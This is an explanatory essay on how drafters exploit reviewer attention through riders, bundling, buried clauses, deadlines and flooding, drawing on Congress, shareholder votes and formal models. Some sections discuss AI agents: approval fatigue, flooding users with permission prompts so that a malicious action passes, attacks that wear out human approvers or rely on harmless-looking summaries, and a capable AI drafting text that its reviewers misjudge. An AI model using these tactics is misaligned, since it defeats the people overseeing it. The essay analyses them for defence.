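# Exploiting reviewer fatigue through bundling, riders and volume

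## How a drafter can use up a reviewer's attention

Legislatures, company boards, shareholders and users of AI software all approve proposals written by others, and they seldom read them in full, which a drafter can exploit. In May 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the US House of Representatives, voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures. A provision on pages 278 and 279 barred the states from regulating AI for ten years. The Washington Examiner reported in June that Greene had not known about the provision and said she would have voted no if she had. She explained in the Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill* that members do not get the full text until very close to the vote.

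The *drafter* of a proposal is whoever writes it, here members and staff of the House, elsewhere a company's management or an AI system. The *ratifier* is the person or body that must approve the proposal before it takes effect, also called the *reviewer* when the subject is how they read it. A *package* is a set of changes that the ratifier must accept or reject together. Each separable change is a *provision*, and a *rider* is a provision unrelated to the package's main subject. (People use "rider" loosely, and Keith (2008) avoids it in *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts*, a Congressional Research Service report, as slang with no agreed scope.) The *fallback* is whatever happens if the ratifier refuses, such as a government shutdown or the old rule staying in force. A package is *must-pass* when its failure would harm the ratifier far more than a bad provision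 inside it.

### Four tactics

A drafter whose provision would lose on its own can attach it to a must-pass package, which in Congress often means a spending bill. For more than a century, the House and Senate have had rules meant to keep other legislation out of spending bills, so that policy disputes do not hold up government funding. According to Keith, these rules are enforced only if a member objects, either chamber can waive them, and the House does not apply its rule to stopgap funding bills. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006), a study of state rules that confine each law to one subject, describes how committee members write the rider in while they alone control the text, openly if enough of them want it and otherwise quietly during drafting. The bill then goes to the full chamber, sometimes under a "closed rule" that forbids amendments. An ordinary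 member may have read the rider and detest it, but she has only one vote on the whole bill, with no way to strike the rider out and no fallback she could live with.

Burying a provision works in any long text, whether or not the text must pass. The drafter keeps the consequential change short and places it among routine provisions, preferably in wording whose effect depends on another document. A US spending bill of November 2004 contained a 60-word paragraph that would have opened Americans' tax returns to agents of two committee chairmen. Senator Kent Conrad complained in the Congressional Record (2004) that the bill and its explanatory text ran to more than 3,600 pages. The reviewer has limited time to read and sees a long text and perhaps a summary, which the drafter may well have written.

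A short request can also hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's computer), gives the example of a request to run one short setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests appeared in 31 of the 290 reports the study examined.

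A drafter gains by delivering a text hours before the vote, because the reviewer then has little chance to find anything wrong with it. If she does find something, there may be no time to send the package back, so refusing it means accepting the fallback. These conditions arise in state legislatures without anyone planning them. Gilbert quotes a textbook on the legislative process, according to which 30 to 40 percent of the bills a session passes may well get final approval in its last week. The reviewer usually cannot tell whether somebody chose the deadline or failed to finish earlier.

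*Flooding* means sending so many proposals, amendments or requests that each gets little scrutiny. Unlike with a bundle, the reviewer decides on each item separately and could in principle refuse only the harmful one, but she has limited attention for the whole queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical safeguards on an AI agent. One prompts the user for permission five times, and the user reads each request. The other prompts the user hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the user is clicking through, so a malicious action at that point goes ahead. Sending more actions to a human for approval can therefore make a policy less safe.

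The comparison is hypothetical, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* documents something close to it. Some users, faced with hundreds of prompts in a session, switch on a mode that lets the agent do everything without asking, even if no drafter meant to tire them. Automatic approval of this kind was involved in 80 of the 290 reports.

### Leverage and concealment

These tactics work by leverage, concealment or both. With *leverage*, the ratifier knows about a provision but approves it because rejecting the whole package would be worse. With *concealment*, the ratifier approves a provision without noticing it or without understanding its effect. Attaching a rider to a must-pass package works mainly by leverage, burying and flooding work mainly by concealment, and a deadline works partly by each.

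Gilbert illustrates leverage with a ten-member legislature. Three members sit on the committee that controls the text. The other seven value a popular measure, A, at 5 and a second measure, B, at −4, with the status quo at 0. The committee members value A at 3 and B at 5. B would lose seven to three on its own, so the committee joins it with A in one bill, which the seven value at 5 − 4 = 1. If the seven cannot remove B, they still prefer the bill to the status quo, and all ten members vote for it.

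Nobody in this example has hidden anything. The seven would still have voted yes if B had left them worse off by any amount less than 5. A worse fallback raises that limit. If refusal meant a shutdown that the seven valued at −10, they would accept a version of B that left them worse off by almost 15.

Concealment and leverage need different remedies. By her own account, Greene would have voted no if she'd had a week with the text. (A politician's word after the event is weak evidence, but she also said she would oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the section still in it.) The seven members would have voted the same way even with a year to read. Better reading defeats concealment, but the only remedies for leverage are a separate vote on the provision or a fallback that the ratifier can bear. Many real cases will mix the two. For example, a reviewer who spots a buried clause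 an hour before a shutdown may have to approve it anyway.

### Fatigue, overload and rational neglect

Concealment depends on poor review, and poor review has several causes that call for different cures.

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to constant clicking when using a coding agent, and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. The *catch rate*, the share of harmful or consequential items that a reviewer stops, is more informative. The usual way to measure it is a *planted test*, in which somebody inserts a harmless item that looks consequential or dangerous and records what the reviewer does. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes an Anthropic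 test of this kind in which 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command.

Even a low catch rate does not show fatigue, because the testers may have been careless from the first prompt. Showing fatigue requires following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI-written code. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while their comments thinned out, but the study did not directly measure whether the code had improved.

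*Overload* means giving reviewers more text than they have time to read. At two minutes a page, one person would have needed about 120 hours to read the 2004 spending bill and its explanatory text. In a 2017 survey of senior congressional staff, discussed in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, 67% said it was very important that members have the time and resources to understand legislation, but only 6% were very satisfied that they do.

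AI agents add to the volume. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who must follow an agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices and output, all of which accumulate faster than anyone can review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through. Rotating reviewers is a sensible measure against fatigue, but it would not reduce the amount of material to review.

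*Rational neglect* can occur even when reviewers are rested and their workload is manageable. Reading a bill takes a member hours, while everybody shares the benefit of catching a bad provision, and one vote among several hundred rarely decides whether a package passes. A member who spends those hours on her constituents instead is behaving sensibly from her own point of view, but if all her colleagues reason the same way, nobody reads the bill. The economist Anthony Downs coined the term "rational ignorance" for the same behavior in voters, who have little reason to do the work of studying the issues when a single ballot changes very little. Giving the reviewer more time would not help, because she has better uses for it. She would need some personal stake in what she finds.

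From outside, the three causes are hard to tell apart. All of them leave the same trace, an approval with few questions asked.

### Compromise and exploitation

Much bundling is open compromise, and some of it leaves everyone better off. In another of Gilbert's examples, each of three legislators badly wants a different policy, which she values at 20, and mildly dislikes the other two, which she values at −2 and −3. If they vote on the policies separately, each one fails by two votes to one. If they combine all three in one bill, every legislator gains 20 − 5 = 15 and the bill passes unanimously. Political scientists call such vote trading logrolling.

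Vote trading can also do harm. Suppose the others' policies are worth −20 and −30 to the third legislator. The first two can still trade votes and pass both policies, for a joint gain of 35, while the third loses 50. But the majority that passes the bill is better off, and everyone in it got something in return for her vote.

Keith reports that defenders of adding other legislation to spending bills say it lets Congress finish its business at the end of a session. They also say that many of the added provisions have already had a thorough review, and that the request often comes from the committee members responsible for the subject, who could not get floor time for a separate bill.

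A provision exploits the ratifiers if they would reject it in a separate vote with full knowledge. The test must also assume, as Gilbert's does, that everybody keeps the promises they have made. Otherwise every logroll would count as exploitation, since each of the three policies above loses on its merits. Under this assumption the three policies pass, because the partners honour their deal. Measure B in the ten-member legislature still fails, because nobody gave the seven anything for their votes. When there is only one ratifier, the test is whether she would approve that one change if she understood it.

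The Senate ran something close to this test on the AI moratorium when it voted on the provision separately and struck it from the bill by 99 to 1, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The margin probably overstates the opposition, because senators have little reason to support a provision they can see will lose. The Markup attributes the defeat to a handful of Republicans who joined a united Democratic side, but they were enough to form a majority, which is all the test requires. The vote is weaker evidence about the House, which had passed the moratorium as part of the whole bill.

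Usually there is no separate vote, and somebody has to guess how it would have gone. Gilbert concedes that judges would be making educated guesses about legislators' preferences. State courts already police bundles under single-subject rules, and they have not settled how to tell an undemocratic combination from ordinary dealmaking, as the Brennan Center's *How Much Is Too Much in a Bill or Amendment?* observes. (The Brennan Center calls the undemocratic kind "logrolling", which is roughly the reverse of Gilbert's usage.)

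A more principled objection is that the ratifiers may have agreed to all this in advance, letting committee leaders control the text and add an occasional rider in return for the work they do. Gilbert answers that such a bargain must have a limit, or it would excuse an endless stream of riders. That seems right, although it leaves open where the limit lies.

The test also doesn't depend on motive or outcome. Some riders do good on balance. If each of the three committee members gained 10 from B instead of 5, the combined bill would be worth 46 to the whole legislature, compared with 44 for A alone. The drafter doesn't have to be scheming either. According to Tax Notes, the tax agency employees who supplied the 2004 paragraph had little time to write it and believed that others would vet it.

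### When an AI system is the drafter

AI systems already write text that people sign off. Coding agents submit changes for human reviewers to accept or reject, and legal drafting has followed on a smaller scale. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written, and the full council learned of this only afterwards. An AI system can produce long texts, or many of them, with almost none of the effort a human drafter would need, so it can overload a reviewer as a by-product of doing its job.

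Researchers also expect people to wear reviewers out on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks on AI agents in which the attacker tries to wear out the human approver, or shows her a harmless-looking summary and relies on her tendency to trust automated output.

Understanding may be a harder problem than attention. Mitchell and colleagues note that users often cannot tell why an agent picked a tool or changed its plan, and that experienced developers cope by trusting the agent's stated plan to match what it will do. Long use may make this worse, since people who stop doing a task tend to lose the skill they need to check it. If a system were much more capable than the people ratifying its amendment, they could read the whole text, rested and unhurried, and still misjudge it. This would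 count as concealment because they would not understand the amendment's effect, but more time to read would not help them.

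## What formal models say about bundled and oversized proposals

Economists and legal scholars have modelled both leverage and concealment. Their models quantify how bad a rider a ratifier will knowingly accept and how likely she is to miss one, but the results depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) sets out the standard model of leverage. A drafter (the "agenda setter") proposes a public budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Each voter has an ideal budget and grows less happy as the actual budget moves away from it in either direction. She votes yes if the proposal is at least as good for her as the fallback. The drafter wants as large a budget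 as possible, knows what every voter wants, and therefore proposes the largest budget that half the voters will accept.

Suppose a voter's ideal school budget is 100, and she minds a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If the fallback is 60, she will accept anything up to 140, which is as far from 100 as 60 is. If the fallback is zero, she will accept up to 200. A town of such voters ends up with a bigger school budget when the law guarantees the school nothing than when it guarantees 60, and the voters are worse off, since they like 200 no better than having no budget at all.

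Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill then before Congress that sought to cut waste by making federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. They warned that the bill might raise spending on any program that most members could not bear to see close, because the agency could confront them with that prospect. They also proposed a test in Oregon, where each school district could raise a sum based on its 1916 spending without a vote, but needed voters' approval for anything more. This left some districts with a generous fallback and many with almost none. Romer and Rosenthal expected the districts with almost none to spend more, other things equal.

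The same reasoning limits the size of a rider. Suppose a package is worth 100 to the ratifier without the rider, and the fallback is worth 0. She will approve the package with any rider that reduces its value to her by up to 100. A reduction of 99 still leaves her 1 better off than the fallback, though the drafter has used up nearly all the package's value. If she can instead refuse and get a clean version after a delay that reduces its value by 10, refusing is worth 90, and she will accept a reduction of only up to 10. In general, the limit is the value of the clean package minus the value of refusing. If she expects only an even chance of getting the clean version after the delay, and the fallback otherwise, refusing is worth 45 and the limit is 55.

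When only the original drafter may rewrite a rejected proposal, the same rider can come back, and the ratifier faces the same choice with less time left. Refusing therefore helps her only if someone else can propose a version without the rider, or if the delay hurts the drafter enough to force a concession.

The model assumes that there is one vote, that nobody trades votes, and that the drafter knows everyone's preferences. Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The assumption about knowledge probably overstates the drafter's power. Suppose the drafter knows only that the largest loss the ratifier will accept is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A rider that imposes a loss of 90 would pass one time in ten. If the drafter gains whatever the ratifier loses, and loses nothing from a refusal, the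 best choice is a rider that imposes a loss of 50, which passes half the time. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) relies on a related effect. When the bargaining procedure is complicated, a proposer cannot be sure how small a share the others will accept, and may offer them a more equal one. That result concerns complicated rules, though, and complicated texts tend to help the drafter.

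### When many people vote

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that thinking several moves ahead may not protect voters from exploitation if the drafter can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. One of the paper's examples has four possible policies and three voters.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | W | X | Y | Z |
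| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Policy Z is in force at the start. In each of three rounds, the drafter proposes a policy to replace the current one. The drafter proposes Y, then X, then W, and voters 1 and 3 approve each one. In the first round, these two voters know that approving Y will lead to W. They also know that rejecting Y would leave Z in place with two rounds to go, enough for the drafter to steer the group to X. Both prefer W to X, so they approve Y, even though it is the policy voter 1 likes least. The group ends with W, which all three voters like less than Z, although none of them has made a mistake.

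The drafter can do this, given enough rounds, whenever every policy other than the drafter's favourite has an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that a drafter can create this condition by bundling. Adding local spending or payments to any decision is enough. Combining issues until the policy has three or more dimensions is almost always enough too, and the drafter may already be content with the status quo on the added issues. Deadlines also help the drafter, because in models where bargaining can continue indefinitely, the prospect of reopening a decision restrains the drafter. A drafter with no natural deadline therefore benefits from inventing one.

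The exception is a voter with a veto. She can always hold out for the fallback, so no sequence of proposals can leave her worse off than the fallback would. A single ratifier has this protection, though an ordinary rider can still take most of what the package is worth to her.

The size of a package's majority is also weak evidence of support for its individual provisions. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example in which seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine provisions although a majority favours seven of them. Each voter likes four provisions and dislikes five, and the drafter has chosen the provisions so that seven of them have four supporters each. If every preference is reversed, the package passes unanimously although a majority opposes seven of its nine provisions. The technique comes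 from gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. The drafter must know in detail what each voter wants, and the model assumes that every provision matters equally to every voter, which real drafters can't count on.

### Mergers and the boards that come with them

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the drafter has no control over what happens if the proposal fails, but a company's board has some. By the time shareholders vote on a merger, the board has already signed the agreement, which may have made refusal more expensive, for example by committing the company to pay a termination fee. If the shares were worth 100 before the board signed and would be worth 90 after a rejection, shareholders will accept a deal worth 95, even though it leaves them worse off than before the signing. Kahan and Rock (2025), in *Explicit and Implicit Bundling in Shareholder Voting on Cleansing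 Acts*, conclude that a yes vote shows at most that shareholders think the deal beats no deal on the day they vote. Delaware courts treat the vote as more than that. Since the Corwin ruling of 2015, an informed and uncoerced vote for a merger by shareholders without a conflict of interest has also barred claims that directors breached their duties, except where a controlling shareholder has a conflict. Shareholders who want the deal therefore cannot approve it without also giving up those claims.

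Managers also attach provisions that protect themselves. In *Bundling and Entrenchment*, Bebchuk and Kamar (2010) looked for staggered boards in 393 mergers of public companies announced between 1995 and 2007. Only some of the directors on a staggered board stand for election each year, so a hostile buyer has to win more than one election to take control. Shareholders in those years generally refused to introduce a staggered board when managers proposed one by itself, but merger planners often included one in the deal. When one of the merging companies survived as the combined firm, a company with a staggered board was significantly more likely to be the survivor than a partner without one. When the merger created a new company, that company was more likely to have a staggered board than the merging companies had been.

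The pattern among survivors might have an innocent explanation, for instance that companies with staggered boards were more likely to buy other companies. The pattern among new companies is harder to explain innocently, because if they had taken their board rules from one parent or the other at random, they would have been no more likely than their parents to have staggered boards. The study is good evidence against the common belief that a company's charter changes only in ways its shareholders favour.

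An older version of the tactic paired a small dividend with a new share structure that gave managers control of the votes. Cox, Ferri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Quieting the Shareholders' Voice* that if shareholders had liked both parts, managers would not have needed to bundle them. They also report legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon's argument about why such "sweeteners" work. If insiders hold 30% of the votes, they need only about 20 of the other 70 points, less than a third of the outside votes. A sweetener whose value is hard to judge helps, because shareholders' estimates will vary widely and insiders need only the votes of those who value it highly.

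In 1992 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to require a separate vote on each matter. Cox and colleagues still found bundling in 6.2% to 28.8% of management proposals, depending on the definition. Bebchuk and Kamar's more basic objection is that the rules let managers make one proposal conditional on the approval of another, which Kahan and Rock call "coupling". A shareholder can then vote separately against a staggered board, but doing so may also defeat the merger that depends on it. Coupling makes the unwelcome provision harder to conceal but leaves managers with as much leverage as before. Kahan and Rock nevertheless prefer it to the present Delaware rule, because a board that openly chooses such a condition has to defend the choice, and a court can ask whether it was coercive.

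### The odds of finding a buried clause

Suppose a package has 400 provisions, one of them harmful, and a reviewer has time to read 40. If she picks at random, she has a 10% chance of reading the harmful one. If ten reviewers all read the same 40, perhaps the ones that a summary mentions, the chance stays at 10%. If each draws her own random sample, the chance that at least one of them reads the harmful provision is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they divide the 400 provisions among themselves, one of them is sure to read it.

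These figures assume that anyone who reads the clause will recognise the harm. If readers recognise it only half the time, they find it 50% of the time when they divide the text and 40% when they sample it independently. The gap narrows because, with independent sampling, more than one person sometimes reads the clause.

Some provisions do harm only in combination, such as a definition near the front and an exemption 300 pages later. Reviewers can catch the harm only if one of them reads both provisions or they compare notes.

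| How ten reviewers read | One harmful clause | Two clauses harmful only together |
|---|---|---|
| All read the same 40 | 10% | 1% |
| Each samples 40 at random | 65% | 9% |
| They divide the 400 at random | 100% | 10% |

Dividing the text among reviewers works far less well against a pair of clauses, although sorting the provisions by subject first could improve the odds. The table also assumes that the drafter doesn't know where the reviewers will look. A drafter who knows which 40 provisions everybody reads can put the clause elsewhere and reduce the chance of detection to zero.

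Padding also helps the drafter. If the text grows to 800 provisions and the reviewers get no more time, a single reviewer's chance of finding the one harmful clause falls to 5%. Ten reviewers who sample provisions independently have a 40% chance of finding it, and ten who divide the reading so that they don't overlap have a 50% chance.

Whether it pays to insert the clause depends on what happens to a drafter who gets caught. Let *p* be the catch rate, *G* the drafter's gain if the clause passes and *L* the penalty if a reviewer finds it. Insertion pays on average when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. To deter it, the penalty must therefore exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. At a catch rate of 10% that is nine times the gain. At 65% it is a little over half the gain. (At 13.6%, the rate at which testers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's planted test, it is more than six times.)

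Often the only consequence of getting caught is that somebody deletes the clause. The penalty is then close to zero, and the drafter gains by inserting clauses at any catch rate below 100%. A stricter rule might strike out every clause the drafter had hidden once a reviewer found one, but even that would not deter much if each clause had a 10% chance of being caught. A drafter who hid nine would have a 39% chance of getting them all through, so about 3.5 would pass on average, compared with 0.9 from hiding just one.

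Effective penalties would have to extend beyond the package to the drafter's job or reputation, or to how closely reviewers read the next draft. But a penalty of nine times the gain would also punish honest mistakes, such as the 2004 paragraph on tax returns that tax agency employees wrote in a hurry. Raising the catch rate is the better first step because it lowers the penalty needed for deterrence.

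### Why a drafter would complicate a text

In the inspection example the text is fixed, but in *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) the drafter chooses how complicated to make it. The drafter has either a good or a bad proposal. The reviewer sees how complicated the text is and decides how thoroughly to understand it, which takes more effort when the text is complicated. She then approves or refuses the proposal based on what she has learned. Drafters with bad proposals copy the level of complexity that drafters with good ones choose, because any other level would reveal that their proposals are bad.

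Simple writing helps a reviewer recognise a good proposal. But if she is already inclined to approve, even drafters with good proposals have a reason not to write simply, because the less she understands, the less evidence she demands before saying yes. Perez-Richet and Prady find that drafters inflate complexity only when the reviewer expects to lose less by approving blindly than by refusing blindly.

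Suppose 70% of proposals are good, and the reviewer loses 30 points by refusing a good one and 20 by approving a bad one. She would lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on average by approving everything unread, and 0.7 × 30 = 21 by refusing everything. She therefore leans towards approval, and drafters may gain by making their proposals more complex. If she lost 100 points by approving a bad proposal, her average loss from approving everything would be 30, so she would lean towards refusal and drafters would simplify. Refusing a must-pass package brings a large loss by definition, so such packages tend to create the conditions for complexity, though they do not guarantee it. The result also requires a limit on how well the reviewer could understand the text, and where the model allows several outcomes, Perez-Richet and Prady select the one that suits drafters with good proposals.

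Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2021), in *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, let the drafter choose the quality of the proposal too. The drafter gains more from a bad proposal if it passes. The reviewer gets an impression of the quality, which complexity makes less reliable, and approves if she thinks the proposal sufficiently likely to be good. The probability she requires is

(fallback − bad) / (good − bad),

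where each word stands for what that outcome is worth to her. If a good package is worth 100, a bad one −50 and the fallback 0, she requires a probability of one in three. If refusal means a shutdown that she values at −40, one in fifteen is enough. The drafter foresees this, and so a worse fallback leads to proposals that are both worse and more complicated. Asriyan and colleagues connect this with evidence from Italy, where politicians proposed worse and more complex laws in periods when the bureaucracy was working badly and leaving things as they were was costly.

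In this model, a complicated text is not proof of bad faith, because a drafter with a good proposal may complicate it when the reviewer already trusts the drafter and might misread a clear version. A drafter with a bad proposal who faces a hostile reviewer may write simply, hoping she will misread it in the drafter's favour. As the interests of drafter and reviewer align more closely, proposals become better but more complicated. Competition makes them better and simpler, because the reviewer can reject a poor text and go to another drafter. This agrees with the rider example, where a second source for the text cut the limit from 100 to 10.

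### Refusing what nobody can read

A ratifier who understood all this might refuse every text she could not read, which would force drafters to write clearly and put an end to concealment. Asriyan and colleagues identify a case in which refusal works completely. Suppose a drafter can always make the quality of a proposal perfectly plain by simplifying it. Drafters with good proposals will do so, so an unclear text must come from someone with a bad proposal. The ratifier therefore refuses it, and drafters have no reason to write bad proposals.

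But drafters often cannot make a proposal perfectly clear. A merger agreement or a tax reform may be hard to follow even when the drafter is honest. Unclear text is then not a reliable sign of a bad proposal, and a ratifier who refuses all unclear texts will lose good proposals along with bad ones. Scepticism can also be self-fulfilling. If the ratifier refuses everything, the drafter gains nothing by writing a good proposal and may as well write a bad one, so the ratifier is right to refuse. This outcome is always possible in the model.

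If the fallback is bad enough, a sceptical reviewer will approve a package even when she is right about what the text contains. In the earlier example, the package is worth 100 and the fallback is worth 0. Suppose she is certain that the unread text hides a clause that lowers the package's value to her by 60. She still approves it, because 40 is better than 0. The drafter didn't need to hide the clause, since the bad fallback already provided enough leverage to lower the package's value by up to 100.

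A drafter gains from hiding a provision only if the ratifier's loss from it exceeds that limit, and refusal can work against such provisions. Suppose the ratifier can get a clean version after a delay that amounts to a loss of 10 for her. The limit is then 10, so a clause that would lose her 60 gets through only if the drafter hides it. She should refuse the unread text whenever she sees more than a one in six chance that it contains the clause, because a one in six chance of losing 60 is as bad for her as the delay. If no clean version were available, she would approve the text even if she were certain the clause was in it.

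She might do better by announcing in advance that she will never approve an unread text. If drafters believed her, they would send readable ones and she would never have to carry out the threat. But when the deadline arrives, she will still prefer the unread package to a shutdown, and the drafters know it. She therefore needs something that makes the threat credible, such as a reputation she would lose by giving in or a compulsory reading period that nobody can waive. Most of the rules against riders in Congress would not do this, since members can waive them. In a large legislature, one member's refusal also achieves nothing unless enough others join her.

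### The case for packages

The best argument for packages is that some good bargains fail if legislators vote on each policy separately. Gilbert's three legislators each badly want one policy and mildly dislike the other two. Suppose they promise to support one another and then vote on the policies one at a time. By the third vote, two of them already have what they wanted and would gain by voting no. The third expects this, so she has no reason to support the second policy. Since the second policy would then fail, the other two have no reason to support the first. Putting all three policies in one bill prevents this, because nobody can get her own policy and then vote against the others. The test for exploitation assumed that people keep their promises, and packages are one way legislators make sure they do.

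Some provisions also belong together. A legislature that votes separately on a new program and on the tax to pay for it may approve the program and refuse the tax. JD Supra's *The SEC Staff's Position on Unbundling* makes the same complaint about the rules on shareholder votes, arguing that voting on each piece can produce an incoherent result and never lets shareholders vote for a coherent whole. Jones and colleagues exclude this problem from their model by assuming that nobody's opinion of one provision depends on whether another passes.

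Packages also save time. At five minutes each, separate votes on 400 provisions would take more than 33 hours. Jones and colleagues find that even random packages do slightly more good than harm on average. When opinion is evenly divided, the expected benefit on a scale from −1 to 1 is about 2/(π√(*nm*)) for *n* voters and *m* provisions. With 101 of each, it is only 0.006, but it grows quickly as people agree more, reaching about 0.2 if each voter has a 60% chance of liking any given provision. Romer and Rosenthal add that a drafter with control of the agenda always produces a decision, whereas open majority voting can cycle through the options without settling on one.

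The small average benefit of packages assumes that someone combined the provisions without any purpose, but critics mostly have a different kind of drafter in mind. The nine-provision example assumes a drafter who knows everyone's preferences and opposes the majority on every point. Real drafters fall somewhere in between. The two sides may also be judging packages by different measures. Jones and colleagues describe five voters who pass a package of three provisions by three votes to two, although a majority supports only one of the three. Anyone who thinks each provision needs a majority will object to the result. But eight of the fifteen individual opinions are in favour and seven are against, so by total satisfaction the voters were right to pass the package.

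The assumption about the fallback matters even more. If a ratifier can quickly get a clean version from somebody else, a known rider can do her no more harm than the delay would, and she can safely refuse a text she cannot read. She keeps most of the benefits of packages at little risk. If only one drafter may write the text and refusal would be ruinous, she has almost no protection, whether or not she reads it. The argument from bargaining is also weaker in that case, because it applies to people who put a package together and each got something for their votes. A ratifier who first sees the text on the day of the vote has usually had no part in the bargain.

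## Riders that passed unread or too late to refuse

Laws against bundling date back to at least 98 BC, when Rome's lex Caecilia Didia banned bills that combined unrelated measures and required an interval of three market days between publishing a bill and voting on it. In England the House of Commons used to "tack" unrelated clauses onto tax bills because the Lords, by custom, could reject a tax bill but not amend it. The Lords condemned the practice in 1702. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold roughly 35 million acres, the Yazoo lands, to four companies through an act whose title described paying the state's troops and protecting the frontier. The companies had bribed many of the legislators, so the title mainly misled the public. The next legislature cancelled the sale, and Georgia's constitution of 1798 barred laws from containing anything not expressed in their titles.

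### The "technical amendment" of 1999

Under American copyright law, a musician who signs away the rights to a recording can usually take them back after 35 years. Congress created this right because an unknown artist has little bargaining power and nobody can tell what a work is worth until it has been on sale. The right does not cover a "work made for hire", which legally belongs to whoever employed or commissioned the artist. A commissioned work counts as made for hire only if it falls into a category listed in the law and both sides agree to the label in writing. Record companies' standard contracts already contained the label, but the list did not mention sound recordings.

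In 1999 Congress added sound recordings to the categories of works that can be "made for hire" under copyright law. Jeweler (2001), in *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the change appeared under the heading "Technical Amendments" in a law that dealt partly with satellite television. Congress passed that law as part of a consolidated spending bill.

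Most of the people negotiating the text knew about the clause. At a hearing in May 2000, Howard Coble, who chaired the copyright subcommittee, said in defence that two staff members had raised the clause several days before the House and Senate negotiators finished, that the whole negotiating staff had discussed it, and that nobody had objected (House Judiciary Committee, *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire*, 2000). Howard Berman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had also known about it and thought it technical. Recording contracts routinely called recordings works for hire, and Marybeth Peters, the head of the Copyright Office, had confirmed that companies and artists routinely registered them that way.

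But registration proved little, because the Copyright Office accepts the label without checking whether it is correct. When Peters testified about the clause itself, in *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire* (2000), she called it a substantive change. Berman's account suggests that the negotiators had asked her about registration practice but not about what the clause would do.

The musicians who stood to lose were not part of the discussions. On November 17 a Los Angeles law firm wrote to California's two senators about the clause. The next day Jack Golodner of the AFL–CIO, the main American union federation, phoned Berman and faxed him the letter. The House was already debating the spending bill and passed it half an hour later.

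Congress repealed the change in October 2000, retroactively to the day it became law, and told the courts to draw no conclusions from either the amendment or its removal. It therefore remained unsettled whether a recording could qualify under another category on the list. The repeal was unusually painless because the first artists could not reclaim their rights until 2013, so nobody had yet lost anything.

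Members never agreed on whether anyone had planned this. John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said people had sought the change for years. Berman had never heard of it in 18 years in Congress, but insisted there had been no conspiracy. Critics blamed the aide Mitch Glazier, who went to work for the record companies' trade association soon afterwards. Record companies did have a serious argument for the clause, since a recording can have many joint authors and its ownership could become unclear if one of them left.

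Artists had also gained from the same sort of procedure. Some celebrities wanted help against people who registered their names as web addresses, and Berman helped add a remedy on the House floor. He doubted that even five members knew what was happening.

### The tax-return clause of 2004

Many people had read the tax-return clause before anyone raised the alarm. It was part of a $388 billion package that combined nine of that year's thirteen spending bills. David Obey, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, told the House that leaders had filed the text at 1 a.m. on Saturday, November 20. Both chambers voted that day. Senator Conrad's page count included the explanatory text. Steny Hoyer, another House Democrat, said in the Congressional Record that the bill alone ran to between 3,300 and 3,400 pages, and that a version with more words per page was about half as long.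 The clause, section 222, took up six lines on page 1,112.

In *Everson Explains IRS Role in Drafting Disclosure Provision in Omnibus Bill* (2004), Mark Everson, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, told Conrad how his staff came to write the provision. Aides on the House Appropriations Committee wanted to visit tax processing centres, as aides on the tax-writing committees already could. The agency's staff copied the right of access without noticing that they had left out the privacy protections that went with it. Their text also set aside every other law on the disclosure of tax returns, so an aide could have published anybody's return without penalty.

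Robert Matsui, a House Democrat, argued on November 24 that there had to be more to the story because no tax official would have written anything so broad. Nine days later Everson confirmed that tax officials had written it. This shows the risk of inferring a plot from the wording of a clause, though it does not prove that everybody involved was innocent.

Bill Young, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said in the Congressional Record (2004) that 17 aides from both chambers and both parties had read every word of this part of the package two days before the House considered it. Young had also discussed the clause on the House floor with the chairman of the tax-writing committee. Obey said he had yet to meet a member who had known of it, although Young and the tax-writing chairman must have known. But Ted Stevens and Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Appropriations Committee, also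 said they had not known.

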